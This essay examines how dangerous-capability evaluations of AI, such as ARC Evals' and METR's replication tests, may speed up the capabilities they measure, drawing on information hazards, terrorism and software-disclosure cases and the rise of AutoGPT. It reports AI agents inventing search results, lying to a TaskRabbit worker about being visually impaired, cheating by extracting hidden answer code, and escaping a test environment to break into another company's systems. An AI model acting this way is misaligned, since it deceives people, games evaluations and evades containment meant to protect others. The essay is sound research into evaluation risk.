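# How testing AI for dangerous capabilities can speed up those capabilities, and how to weigh that risk

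## What dangerous-capability evaluations are, and why they might do harm

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping to make a weapon. It measures ability rather than inclination, so a model that passes might never do such things in normal use. AI companies test their own models, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and independent groups such as the nonprofit METR (formerly ARC Evals) also run evaluations. The results help companies decide how to guard or release a model, and they give governments some early warning of dangerous capabilities.

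Publishing the findings can also do harm. For example, if they show a model carrying out a fraud, both software companies and criminals can learn what to try next. Dangerous capabilities, or AI capabilities in general, may then arrive sooner, an effect known as acceleration. Evaluators were already worried about this in 2023, when these tests were new and models mostly failed them.

### From a threat to a score

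An evaluator starts by choosing a threat, meaning a specific way that something a model can do could lead to disaster. Many impressive skills pose no such threat. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a workable definition of a dangerous skill as one that substantially lowers a current obstacle to a realistic harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine candidates, including hacking, deception, acquiring weapons and "self-proliferation".

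Beth Barnes, who founded ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), chose to test for something close to self-proliferation. In its early work, the team tested whether a model could copy itself onto new computers, acquire money and other resources, and avoid shutdown. Barnes explained in a 2023 talk that many plausible stories about an AI catastrophe include a stage at which a model is multiplying and becoming hard to switch off, perhaps because someone has stolen it or because nobody notices one rogue program among millions of customers. She acknowledged that this choice would miss some dangers. For example, a model might help somebody make a biological weapon without being able to operate a computer on its own.

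Nobody can safely test a threat of that size whole, so evaluators break it into tasks. ARC Evals wrote tasks such as finding a password on a server, creating a Bitcoin wallet, and renting a machine and setting up a language model on it. *RepliBench*, a later test of the same threat by the AI Security Institute, more systematically broke replication into four abilities that a model would need: getting hold of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), getting itself running on new machines, paying for them, and keeping control of them. It tested these abilities with 20 evaluations made up of 65 tasks. A model that cannot do the component tasks probably cannot replicate, but a model that can do every one of them might still fail to combine them.

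A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is software that carries out what the model writes. ARC Evals' scaffold gave the model a goal and a short list of commands. One command ran code on a server, another only let the model reason in writing, and a third assigned a subtask to a new copy of the model. The scaffold ran each command the model chose, added the output to the model's next prompt, and repeated the process. A model connected to software in this way is called a language-model agent.

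Barnes showed an audience how text-davinci-003, then one of the most capable public models, tried to improve its own scaffold. It had to add a notice telling the model how much of its context window (the text that it can take in at once) remained. The model sensibly asked a new copy of itself to find where the program already dealt with the context window. The new copy searched the file and saved the results, but there were no matches. It then opened the saved file and found it blank, but still reported that it had found matches and invented a summary of them. The original copy then had to work from a description of code that did not exist. In other runs, the model deleted the files on its own server. Barnes doubted that further training would fix these failures, because the model kept confusing the server, the model and the program. Still, it had grasped that it could run code and divide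 a job into parts, and a few years earlier, asking whether a model could replicate would hardly have made sense.

A failure like that can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluator set it up badly. Elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can through prompting, better tools or further training, is largely meant to settle which it is. Under METR's guidelines, an evaluator practises on one set of tasks and takes the score from another. Some failures on the scored tasks are spurious, such as when a bug cut off the instructions, the model refused on ethical grounds, or it submitted an answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. The evaluator fixes these or counts the run as a success, because a little more work would remove them. A failure counts as real when there is no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a hard technical point, or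 when a fix for one task would hurt performance on others. METR presented these guidelines as informed guesswork and had not yet run a full evaluation with them.

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), ARC Evals' full report on the replication test, covers four agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The best agent completed four of the twelve tasks, all among the easier ones. It found the password, made a phone call, listed news articles and looked something up on Wikipedia. Another agent, whose task was to make sure that its scaffold would restart after a crash, issued a command that would have shut down the scaffold if it had been running on the same machine.

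Scoring has become harder as the models have improved. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same kind of scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours (95% confidence interval: 13 to 11,400 hours) if those runs were excluded. METR considered none of these figures robust, but a reader who saw only one of them couldn't tell.

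The evaluator's last step is to report the results, and caveats can get lost here too. OpenAI gave ARC early access to GPT-4, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating. People remembered a different result from that round of tests. An agent hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The worker jokingly asked whether the customer was a robot, and the model replied that it had a vision impairment. METR's *The TaskRabbit example* explains that the opening prompt already contained the instruction to hire a human. A researcher carried out the model's browsing commands by hand, and at one point overwrote its reasoning with a hint to go back to the worker. The CAPTCHA expired before the agent could use the answer. The evaluators had not expected the example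 to attract so much attention.

ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and it became METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) that December, according to METR's *Updates*. METR relies mainly on donations and accepts no funding from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. METR's *Evaluation reports* includes tests it ran in partnership with the developer and tests it ran with no company involved, such as those of the Chinese DeepSeek models. Unlike the models that failed in 2023, current models could copy themselves from one test machine to another, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026).

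### Four ways for a test to backfire

In the same 2023 talk, Barnes addressed the objection that her own work might do harm by getting models to do dangerous things, and she described four ways this could happen.

A startup might watch an agent deceive someone and realise that the same ability, put to a harmless use, would make a good product. That would speed up AI as a whole, even though nobody intended any harm. A criminal might watch the same demonstration and copy it. The evaluators' techniques might leak and help other people get more out of the models they already had. Barnes also thought it all too plausible that people would try to raise the score for its own sake, even though evaluators had devised it as a measure of something bad.

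In *Managing risks of our own work*, a companion to the 2023 report, ARC Evals wrote that the possibility of advancing agents' capabilities was "not merely hypothetical", and it already knew of one imitator. Shevlane and colleagues, several of whom worked at leading AI companies, gave a similar warning and added two risks that Barnes had not mentioned. Other people could train their models on the test questions, and evaluators might deliberately train a dangerous model to study it. Where such training takes real invention, Shevlane and colleagues likened it to gain-of-function research, in which virologists give a virus new abilities.

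In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguished several types. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Sometimes just demonstrating that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to particular ideas or data, even if they are already public. An adversary has countless ways of doing harm to search through, and anyone who points out the most potent ones shortens that search.

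Barnes's routes fit these categories fairly well. The startup is an idea hazard, because its founders need only the knowledge that a model can do the thing, not the evaluators' code. Leaked prompts, scaffolds and training methods are a data hazard. The criminal is mostly an attention hazard, at least where the model is already on sale and anyone could find the trick. If the evaluators tested an unreleased model, he may be learning something new, which brings the case closer to an idea hazard. Chasing the score is also an attention hazard, because a published number makes one ability more salient than the rest and gives people a target, even though it reveals no method.

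These differences limit what an evaluator can achieve by editing a report. Cutting the code and transcripts removes much of the data hazard, but an idea hazard remains because the headline alone is enough to convey the idea.

A test can also do harm more directly, by going wrong while it is running. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. CSIS describes the models as looking for information that would help them cheat on the test. Barnes's four routes to harm would exist even if every test were safely contained.

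### Why evaluators cannot simply try less hard

Evaluators who try to avoid the problem by holding back, with plain prompts, crude scaffolds and no new techniques of their own, get a score that reflects their effort more than the model's abilities. METR points out that once a company releases a model widely, users will try many different ways of getting more out of it. A thief or an employee can retrain it, and a company might even adjust a model so that it fails the known tasks but keeps most of the underlying skill. An evaluator who tries less hard than these people will underestimate what they can do with the model. Even small changes to a model can matter. ARC Evals found that the release version of GPT-4 completed a few more of the replication tasks than the early version, although OpenAI had trained it further only to make it more helpful and harmless.

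The 2023 report shows how restraint in testing limits what an evaluation can conclude. ARC Evals used publicly available techniques and did not retrain the models, so it could conclude only that casual users were highly unlikely to come close to the threshold. The results put no upper limit on what agents built on retrained models might do, and ARC Evals thought scaffolds could well improve rapidly.

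Trying harder to draw out a model's capabilities can produce methods that other people could misuse. METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that another team would be unlikely to beat their score by much. An evaluator who can honestly sign this probably has prompts and a scaffold about as good as anyone's, and perhaps better, which a startup or a criminal would like to have. Keeping them secret helps somewhat, but it makes the result harder for outsiders to check, and someone has to guard the secret. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

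In principle an evaluator could match the best outside users and go no further, but nobody knows how good those users are until they show what they can do. Barnes's answer was to keep techniques unpublished by default and to ask how much evaluators were adding to what AI companies and the public were doing anyway. This leaves open how much acceleration each route causes and whether the warning that evaluations provide is worth it.

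## How news that something can be done changes what people attempt

The startup founder and the criminal Barnes describes both learn from a published test that somebody has already got a model to do the task. The news gives neither of them any new skill, and whether it changes anything depends on what they would have done without it.

### A model of who starts trying

Suppose that a person attempts a project if two conditions hold. The project has to occur to them, and their estimate of the chance of success, p, multiplied by the value of success to them, V, has to exceed the drawbacks of trying, c. The second condition is pV > c, or equivalently p > c/V. The drawbacks include the money and time spent, the risk of getting caught, and the loss of whatever else the person could have done instead.

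If an attempt costs $10 and returns $100 when it succeeds, it is worth making only when the chance of success is above 10%. Someone who puts that chance at 5% expects a return of $5 and doesn't try. If a credible report that somebody has done it then raises their estimate to 30%, the expected return rises to $30, and they try.

Publication can also change the other terms. Publicity makes more people think of the project. If a thousand people would find it worthwhile but only ten have thought of it, at most ten will try. Publicity that raises the number to 200 multiplies the attempts by twenty, without anyone changing their estimate of the odds. Published details lower the cost. If released code cuts it from 10 to 4, the person who believed in a 5% chance goes ahead without becoming more optimistic.

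News of success changes the decision only for people near the threshold. Someone who already put the chance of success at 15% would have tried anyway. Someone who faces a cost of 50 needs better than even odds, so they still won't try at 30%. Conversely, a credible report of failure that lowers a person's estimate from 15% to 5% stops an attempt. OpenAI's statement that early versions of GPT-4 were ineffective at replicating themselves may have slightly discouraged anyone who was hoping otherwise.

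News that something can be done can persuade people to try without making them more able to succeed. Suppose 50 people are already trying, each with a one-in-ten chance, so five succeed. News of a success draws in 200 less able people, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance, so two of them succeed. Attempts have risen fivefold, but successes have risen only from five to seven. If the newcomers had instead been experts held back only by doubt, with the same one-in-ten chance as the first group, the news would have produced 20 more successes. So a forecast of the harm has to start from who is close to trying and how able they are, which outsiders can rarely observe.

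The model is crude, and a terrorist may not weigh payoffs the way an investor does. In the model, a false or exaggerated warning also has the same effect as an accurate one if the audience believes it.

### The al-Qaeda memo

On April 15, 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, sent a message about germ weapons to Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. He wrote that al-Qaeda had overlooked these weapons, dangerous as they were, until "the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy had kept saying how worried it was that people could make them simply, from materials that were easy to get. The journalist Alan Cullison later found the message on a computer he had bought in Kabul, and René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote it in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

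That message illustrates most of the model. The warnings gave al-Qaeda's leaders the idea for the project and suggested that it would be cheap and likely to work. Al-Zawahiri thought the payoff would be high because the weapons were at least as destructive as nuclear ones and very hard to defend against. He also considered cost, recommending finding a specialist as the "fastest, safest, and cheapest way". He and Atef started a programme the next month with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

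Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, connects his remark about warnings to a television appearance in November 1997 by William Cohen, the US secretary of defense. Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. Leitenberg considers this greatly exaggerated and argues that such inflated predictions "induced interest in BW [biological weapons] in the wrong audiences". Pita and Gunaratna call Cohen only a possible source of the warnings, though they mention an allegation that a photograph of him with the bag turned up in Afghanistan.

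George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, instead said that al-Qaeda became interested in weapons of mass destruction after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. If so, al-Qaeda still learned from news that something could be done, but the news was an attack rather than a warning. The ambition also predated the memo. Al-Qaeda's military committee had a subcommittee for such weapons under the structure it adopted in the early 1990s, and bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty in 1998. American warnings probably turned this existing ambition towards biology. The memo is good evidence for that, because al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to give his enemies undeserved credit, but it doesn't show how long al-Qaeda would otherwise have taken to think of biological weapons.

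The programme went badly. Its first recruit, the Pakistani microbiologist Abdur Rauf Ahmed, travelled to Europe, visited a high-security laboratory and reported that he had achieved little. He could not get a disease-causing strain of anthrax, and he complained about money. According to Leitenberg, he was also unwilling to do the laboratory work himself. Al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. Ahmed's successor, Yazid Sufaat, was a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree. He worked in Kandahar for some months in 2001, until the American-led invasion drove al-Qaeda out of its laboratory. Malaysia arrested him that December.

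Leitenberg concludes that the group apparently never obtained a dangerous strain. But in March 2005 a US presidential commission found that the programme was more advanced than analysts had assumed. It cited reports that al-Qaeda had isolated an agent it called only "Agent X", which Leitenberg takes to be anthrax, though the commission had doubts about their reliability. On either view, the warnings helped to cause an attempt. That attempt had produced no weapon when a war cut it short after about two and a half years, and nobody knows what a better-funded programme would have achieved in ten.

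### Attacks before and after a software flaw becomes public

One memo can show that an effect exists but not how large it is. Researchers can come closer to measuring it in computer security, because a flaw in a program often becomes public on a known date and they can count attacks before and after. A zero-day attack is one that uses a flaw before the public knows about it.

*Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) describes a study that the two researchers first presented in 2012. They used data from the security company Symantec on 11 million computers between 2008 and 2011, and on about 300 million files that users had downloaded. They started with a public database of known flaws and identified the malicious programs that exploited each one. They then took the digital fingerprints of those programs from Symantec's antivirus records and searched the download history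 for the first time each file appeared. If a file had reached a user's computer before the flaw became public, they counted a zero-day attack.

Bilge and Dumitras found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. These attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and 15 of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million machines in the data. After disclosure, the data showed between 183 and 85,000 more variants of the malicious files every day, and Bilge and Dumitras estimated that the volume of attacks grew by up to 100,000-fold. For 42% of the flaws that attackers began to exploit only after disclosure, the first attack came within 30 days.

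These numbers don't measure how many people attempted attacks. They count variants, which are files, and one criminal can repackage the same attack thousands of times to get past antivirus software. Bilge and Dumitras doubt that repackaging alone could explain so large a rise and think that other criminals were reusing attacks that had already worked. Somebody had already found all 18 flaws worth exploiting, so the same multiplier may not apply to an ordinary flaw. The method probably also undercounts early attacks, because the fingerprints came from files that Symantec's software had become able to detect, and a variant that disappeared before then would not have been counted. A rise in attacks may also be what exposes a flaw, in which case some of the increase would have happened anyway.

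Another difficulty is that disclosure usually includes much more than the news that an attack is possible. It may include a technical description of the flaw and sometimes code that demonstrates it. The manufacturer's patch also reveals information, because an attacker can compare the repaired program with the old one, see what changed, and attack people who have not yet updated. In the model's terms, disclosure draws attention, proves that an attack is possible and lowers the cost, all within a few days. Unlike news alone, it also passes on skill, because someone who could never have written an attack can run a copy of one.

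More recent evidence is weaker. Bright Defense's *80+ Zero-Day Exploit Statistics*, a compilation by a security vendor, includes a count by the company VulnCheck of flaws known to be under attack in 2025. Of these, 47.7% had catalogue numbers from the same year, so attackers were exploiting new flaws quickly. The count mixes flaws that attackers found themselves with flaws they learned about from a disclosure, and the vendor has a commercial interest in the threat because it sells protection. The figure is consistent with the older result on speed but adds no evidence about cause.

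Still, Bilge and Dumitras report that most participants in the long debate over publishing software flaws agree that disclosure increases attacks. Supporters of full disclosure even count on this, because the threat of attack makes manufacturers issue patches faster.

### Forty thousand molecules that nobody made

A 2022 drug-discovery study is the closest of these cases to a dangerous-capability evaluation, because its researchers set out to learn what harm an AI system could do and then published the answer. Sean Ekins, who runs Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company that uses AI to look for medicines, describes the background in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to speak at a 2021 conference about how its technology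 could be misused. No one at the company had thought about this before.

The company had a generative model that proposed new molecules and normally avoided those it predicted to be toxic. Ekins's colleague Fabio Urbina changed it to look for toxic ones. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold, including the nerve agent VX, several other known chemical weapons, and new structures it predicted to be more toxic than any publicly known agent.

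Urbina, Ekins and two co-authors described the result in a short commentary in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They gave the general approach but showed the details only to the reviewers, and they never released the list of molecules. Spiez Laboratory approved the text before they submitted it, and the editor and reviewers then cut more. After five months of these checks, the journal accidentally released the article before telling the authors.

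The researchers had worried about the effect that the model describes. In the Radiolab documentary *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022), Urbina recalls thinking that "we could inspire instead of prevent". They went ahead because the necessary tools and data were already public, so other people might be doing the same thing unnoticed. White House officials and fellow scientists asked for the list, but Ekins refused. He feared that chemists would work out which molecules were easiest to make and then make them. Urbina kept the file encrypted on a computer with no internet connection.

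Most of the response was the official attention they had hoped for. Ekins lists briefings for the White House and for the Australia Group, a group of governments that coordinates export controls on chemical and biological materials. The FBI telephoned him, and the press covered the story worldwide. Companies, institutes and government bodies also got in touch about collaborations and "business ideas", so the article attracted people who wanted to build something. He reports no misuse, though he probably would not have heard about a secret attempt. On his closing slide, he still asks whether this should have happened at all.

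Nobody synthesised or tested the molecules, so readers of *Nature Machine Intelligence* could not be certain that the new structures were poisonous. They did learn that such a model was easy to redirect, as the 2026 review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons of mass destruction at George Mason University, told Radiolab that she found the article a little too alarmist. She compared the list to the ingredients for a cake, and agreed with the presenter that it would take a top chef with a full kitchen staff to bake one. Even chemists who only try to modify a known agent often fail.

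Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) raise another doubt in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*. They note that traditional chemical weapons remain easier to produce than anything new, because ways of making them are known and partly published. A would-be poisoner who learns that a new route is possible may therefore still choose the best old one. Brackmann and colleagues help to run the Spiez conference, and one of them, Cédric Invernizzi, also co-wrote the commentary.

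*Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (Campbell, Herington and White, 2026) describes a chemical attack as a chain in which someone has to choose a method, design the substance, manufacture it, test it and deploy it. How hard each step is depends on whether the attacker is a layperson, a committed small group or a state. Suppose that a group has an even chance at each of these five steps and must succeed at all of them. It then succeeds about 3% of the time. An AI system that makes the design step certain raises this to about 6%. With the earlier payoff of 100 and cost of 10, an attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 10%, so a group that understood its position would still not try. A group that had read only the headlines, and took design to be the main obstacle, might put its chances at 30% and start.

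The other steps may not stay this hard. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an expert report for the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, concludes that AI tools could be misused to reduce the expertise and time needed to design toxic chemicals. It also identifies automated laboratories as a concern, since they depend less on the practical know-how that amateurs have often lacked. These laboratories are still found mainly in advanced research settings, but they are becoming commercially available and people can increasingly run them remotely.

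### When hiding a result draws attention to it

Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire. An adversary who notices his enemy trying hard to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable and put more effort into exploring it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, tried to ban it. In the model, visible secrecy raises both the believed chance of success and the believed payoff, because people seldom guard something that doesn't work.

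The argument applies only to suppression that the audience can see. An evaluator who never mentions a result sends no signal. Publishing a report with a chapter blacked out sends one, as does withdrawing a paper that has already circulated. The molecule list falls somewhere in between, because its owners announced that it existed and then refused to show it to anyone. Several people asked for it, though they might have asked just as eagerly if Ekins had offered it freely. His refusal did keep the list out of circulation.

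The *Spycatcher* case may also be a misleading comparison for weapons. A curious reader only had to buy a copy, so a small increase in interest could produce a sale. Someone who suspects that a secret capability is valuable still has to build it. Suppression should therefore backfire most where trying takes little effort, as with a prompt that anyone can type into a public model. Where an attempt needs a laboratory and years of work, the benefit of withholding the details probably outweighs the risk from the curiosity that secrecy arouses.

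### Memorable cases and missing skill

All of this evidence may suffer from selection bias. The al-Qaeda memo is famous because a reporter happened to buy the computer it was on. Cohen spoke on national television, and nobody has counted the extremists who heard about the bag of sugar and did not change their plans. A fair test would start from a list of public warnings and count how many led to an attempt within a fixed period, such as five years. Selection can also make the effect look smaller than it is, because people who quietly try and fail leave no record. The software study has much less of this problem because it searched millions of computers by a fixed method, but it could not separate the effect of the news from that of the technical details released with it.

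The other objection is that most attempts fail. In the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026), Peter Bergen reviews terrorists' record with unconventional weapons. Aum Shinrikyo recruited scientists and had hundreds of millions of dollars, yet its sarin killed 13 people in a crowded subway. Its attempt at anthrax was even less successful because the cult had acquired a harmless vaccine strain, as Pita and Gunaratna recount. Al-Qaeda in Iraq set off chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, but the victims died from the blasts rather than the gas. The Islamic State at one point taxed a population larger than New York City's and still produced only weak mustard gas.

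Simple weapons have often been far deadlier than exotic ones. A gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five, and according to the FBI their sender was a US government researcher who was one of the country's leading specialists. So an exciting report about an exotic weapon could save lives if it led a group to waste money on something it could not make. Relying on this would be reckless, because a group can pursue simple and exotic weapons at the same time.

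The objection is weaker if AI supplies the missing skill. Bergen still thinks that, on the historical record, the fear of terrorists with such weapons is overblown, but he now expects AI and synthetic biology to lower the barriers. He cites a July 2026 test by the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism, in which a third of 27 AI models gave "real assistance" towards planning or making a weapon for a mass-casualty attack. In another study from that month, former members of the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram said that the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, though not weapons of mass destruction. When people hear that a model on sale can do a dangerous job, those attracted by the news can get some of the skill from the model itself.

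Lack of skill also does little to stop Barnes's other reader, the startup founder. Software engineers who see an agent do something new can usually build something similar. Trying may take only a few weekends, and they don't risk prison if they fail. Many are likely to be near the threshold for trying, and a large share of those who try will end up with something that works.

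## Copycat products and copied methods

A published test becomes a product when someone sees the result, builds software that does something similar, finds a use people will pay for, and attracts imitators. The best-documented example is AutoGPT, a program that let GPT-4 pursue a goal with little human help. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer in Edinburgh, started it in March 2023, two days after OpenAI published a summary of ARC Evals' tests.

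### What agent builders already had

The main parts of a language-model agent were public before GPT-4 was. Three appeared within about a month of each other in autumn 2022. Nat Friedman, an investor, released natbot, a short program that let GPT-3 control a web browser. Researchers at Princeton and Google published ReAct, a prompting method in which the model writes a thought, chooses an action, reads the outcome and repeats. Harrison Chase released LangChain, an open-source toolkit for linking prompts and tools together.

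ARC Evals' scaffold worked on the same principle, but it also let the model hand subtasks to copies of itself. That idea was public too. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, points out in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that in 2016 he had described models solving hard problems by breaking them into parts.

Investors were also already funding companies that were trying to build commercial AI assistants. By April 2023, Adept had raised $415 million and Inflection $225 million, as Kahn reported in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (2023).

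### Whether AutoGPT drew on the evaluation

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with it, covered ARC's tests in about a page. It listed some of the tasks, such as phishing a particular person and setting up an open-source model on a new server, and reported that GPT-4 had been ineffective at replicating itself and acquiring resources. A footnote outlined the agent's loop and described ARC's investigation of whether the program could use a small amount of money to make more, but it included no code or prompts.

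The next day, a graphic designer named Jackson Greathouse Fall gave GPT-4 a budget of $100, told it to make as much money as possible, and carried out its instructions himself. His tweet about it got more than 95,000 likes in five days, according to Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet culture. People began copying the experiment, which became known as HustleGPT. One of them, a developer who goes by Rico, credited Fall on March 16 and gave his own version a budget of £1,500. By then the press had reported on the safety tests. Mezha.Media, a Ukrainian technology site, described ARC's work the day after the launch.

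Richards announced his project early on March 16, tweeting that he was "Inspired by @jacksonfall and the tests carried out during the #GPT4 Risk assessment" (reproduced in Know Your Meme's *Auto-GPT*). He called the program EntrepreneurGPT and wanted to see whether GPT-4 could thrive in business if it had autonomy. He didn't name ARC, but ARC's tests were the ones in which GPT-4 tried to make money on its own, so he almost certainly meant those. He must have learned of them from OpenAI or the press, because ARC's own account, METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023), came out a day later.

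It is less clear how much Richards took from them. His first version looked more like Fall's experiment than ARC's, since he carried out simple tasks for the program and said he would "simply be its body". AutoGPT gained the ability to run its own code on April 1, according to Brevis Research's *AutoGPT* (2026), an anonymous history of the project. The post announcing this drew 4.2 million views, compared with about 40,000 for a demonstration two days earlier. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy shared it on April 2 and called such programs the next frontier of prompt engineering. By April 3, AutoGPT was the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub. ARC's agent could already run its own code, the feature that made AutoGPT famous, but letting a model do this is a fairly obvious step.

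OpenAI had reported a failure, which should have discouraged Richards if he read it as evidence about his own chances. Instead, he seems to have taken from it the idea for a project to give the model some autonomy and see whether it could make a living. Even when evaluators find no danger, their description of a test can be enough to prompt someone to start building.

Richards later commercialized the idea. According to Brevis Research, his company received a $12 million investment led by Redpoint Ventures in October 2023, and AutoGPT now runs a platform on which anyone can build and deploy agents. OpenUK's profile *A Fireside Chat* (2024) traces the project to his background in games and reports that he made it open-source to keep a few corporations from controlling powerful AI. Founders' accounts of their motives tend to change as they retell them, so his tweet from the day he started is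 better evidence of what prompted him.

Some users gave the agent dangerous goals again, at least as a joke. One version, ChaosGPT, had instructions to destroy humanity. A commenter on *On AutoGPT*, an online essay from that April, reported that people in the project's chat room most often tested the agent by telling it to make paperclips. This refers to a thought experiment in which an AI with that goal wipes out humanity.

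### Whether somebody else would have built it

Christiano argues that tools like LangChain and AutoGPT were "developed and explored several times independently" and caught on before they worked. In an earlier case of independent discovery, he says, several people separately found within two months of GPT-3's release that the model did better when it reasoned step by step. The trick spread little at first because few people had access to the model and the trick didn't yet work very well.

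BabyAGI is the best test of his claim. Yohei Nakajima, a partner at a Seattle venture capital firm, built it in the same few weeks as AutoGPT. He told Kahn that he had seen people use ChatGPT as a startup "co-founder" during the HustleGPT craze and wondered whether GPT-4 could run the whole company. He did not credit a safety test with giving him the idea. On March 27, in a widely shared Twitter thread, Chen (2023) quoted someone's "AI founder" experiment that matches Nakajima's description. The program received an objective and an instruction that its first task was to create its next task. It then wrote and reordered its own to-do list as it worked.

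BabyAGI and AutoGPT are not fully independent, because Nakajima and Richards were both responding to HustleGPT and the release of GPT-4. But Nakajima wrote a different program and arrived at a similar loop without any apparent help from the evaluation. Together with ReAct, natbot and ARC's own agent, this is good evidence that several people invented the basic design separately. If Richards had never heard of ARC's tests, people would probably still have been playing with autonomous GPT-4 programs by the end of March. The evaluation may have brought the craze forward by days or a few weeks, or not at all if Richards would have built the same thing after seeing only Fall's tweet.

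AutoGPT's popularity would have been harder to replace than its design. It gave the category its name and had more than 33,000 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users) by April 12. BabyAGI's first version only wrote answers and could not act on them. Developers, including a team from LangChain, soon made versions that could, and users set them to find sales leads and to write and debug software. Without AutoGPT, fewer developers might have built on BabyAGI in this way. Christiano also had a stake in the argument, since he had helped start ARC Evals and wanted it to publish more, but the dates mostly support him.

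Before the launch, OpenAI hired forecasters to consider this kind of acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising GPT-4 more quietly would reduce it. But OpenAI had learned from recent releases that quiet publicity has a limited effect when people can try a striking new ability for themselves. HustleGPT is a good example, since Fall needed only a subscription and $100.

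ARC Evals' full report came out around the start of August 2023, about four months after AutoGPT became famous, so it could not have started any of this. It also left out the transcripts and the details of the agents. Its findings fit Christiano's remark that agents caught on before they worked. Even ARC's best agent failed most of the tasks, and by then developers had been building on AutoGPT for months.

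### Automated hacking

Agents that break into computers might seem a better place to look for an effect, because hacking tests closely resemble penetration testing, in which companies already pay people to attack their systems and find weaknesses. A model that passes a hacking test could do some of that work.

The first published results for GPT-4 would have disappointed a founder. Security experts hired by OpenAI found that the model could explain some software flaws if the program fit in its context window, but was poor at writing code to exploit them. It did no better than existing tools at scouting a network, exploiting flaws or moving between machines. OpenAI blamed the model's tendency to make things up and its limited context window. A founder could have treated these as problems to solve, though anyone who tried GPT-4 on a hacking task would have found the same ones.

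In April 2024, Richard Fang, Daniel Kang and two colleagues at the University of Illinois reported that a GPT-4 agent had exploited 87% of 15 already public flaws when given their official descriptions, but only 7% without them. The agent was 91 lines of code and used ReAct and LangChain. OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish their prompt, and they offered it only on request.

A company could therefore buy most of what it needed to repeat this, or get it for free. The model came from OpenAI, the scaffold from developers, and the descriptions from public databases. The researchers added evidence that these parts worked together on real flaws, and that the model was much better at exploiting a known weakness than at finding one. A company could use the second finding to decide what to build first.

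XBOW, one of the best-known companies selling AI penetration testing, started in January 2024, three months before the Illinois result, so that paper cannot have prompted its founding. Its founder, Oege de Moor, came from GitHub, where his group had worked on the coding assistant Copilot. The paper may have helped him win customers or investors, or encouraged a rival who started later, but establishing that would take a statement from one of those people. The evidence that an evaluation led to a product is weaker here than for AutoGPT, whose founder credited one himself.

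### What a published method gives a product builder

News of a result can prompt someone to attempt the same thing, and a published method also saves them some work. Barnes, in *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* (2023), said that her organisation, ARC Evals, did not by default publish the techniques it discovered. By March 2024 the organisation, now called METR, had decided to share a good deal. It released a set of tasks, software for writing and running them, a sample testing protocol, guidelines for elicitation, and research on how much elicitation improves an agent's score.

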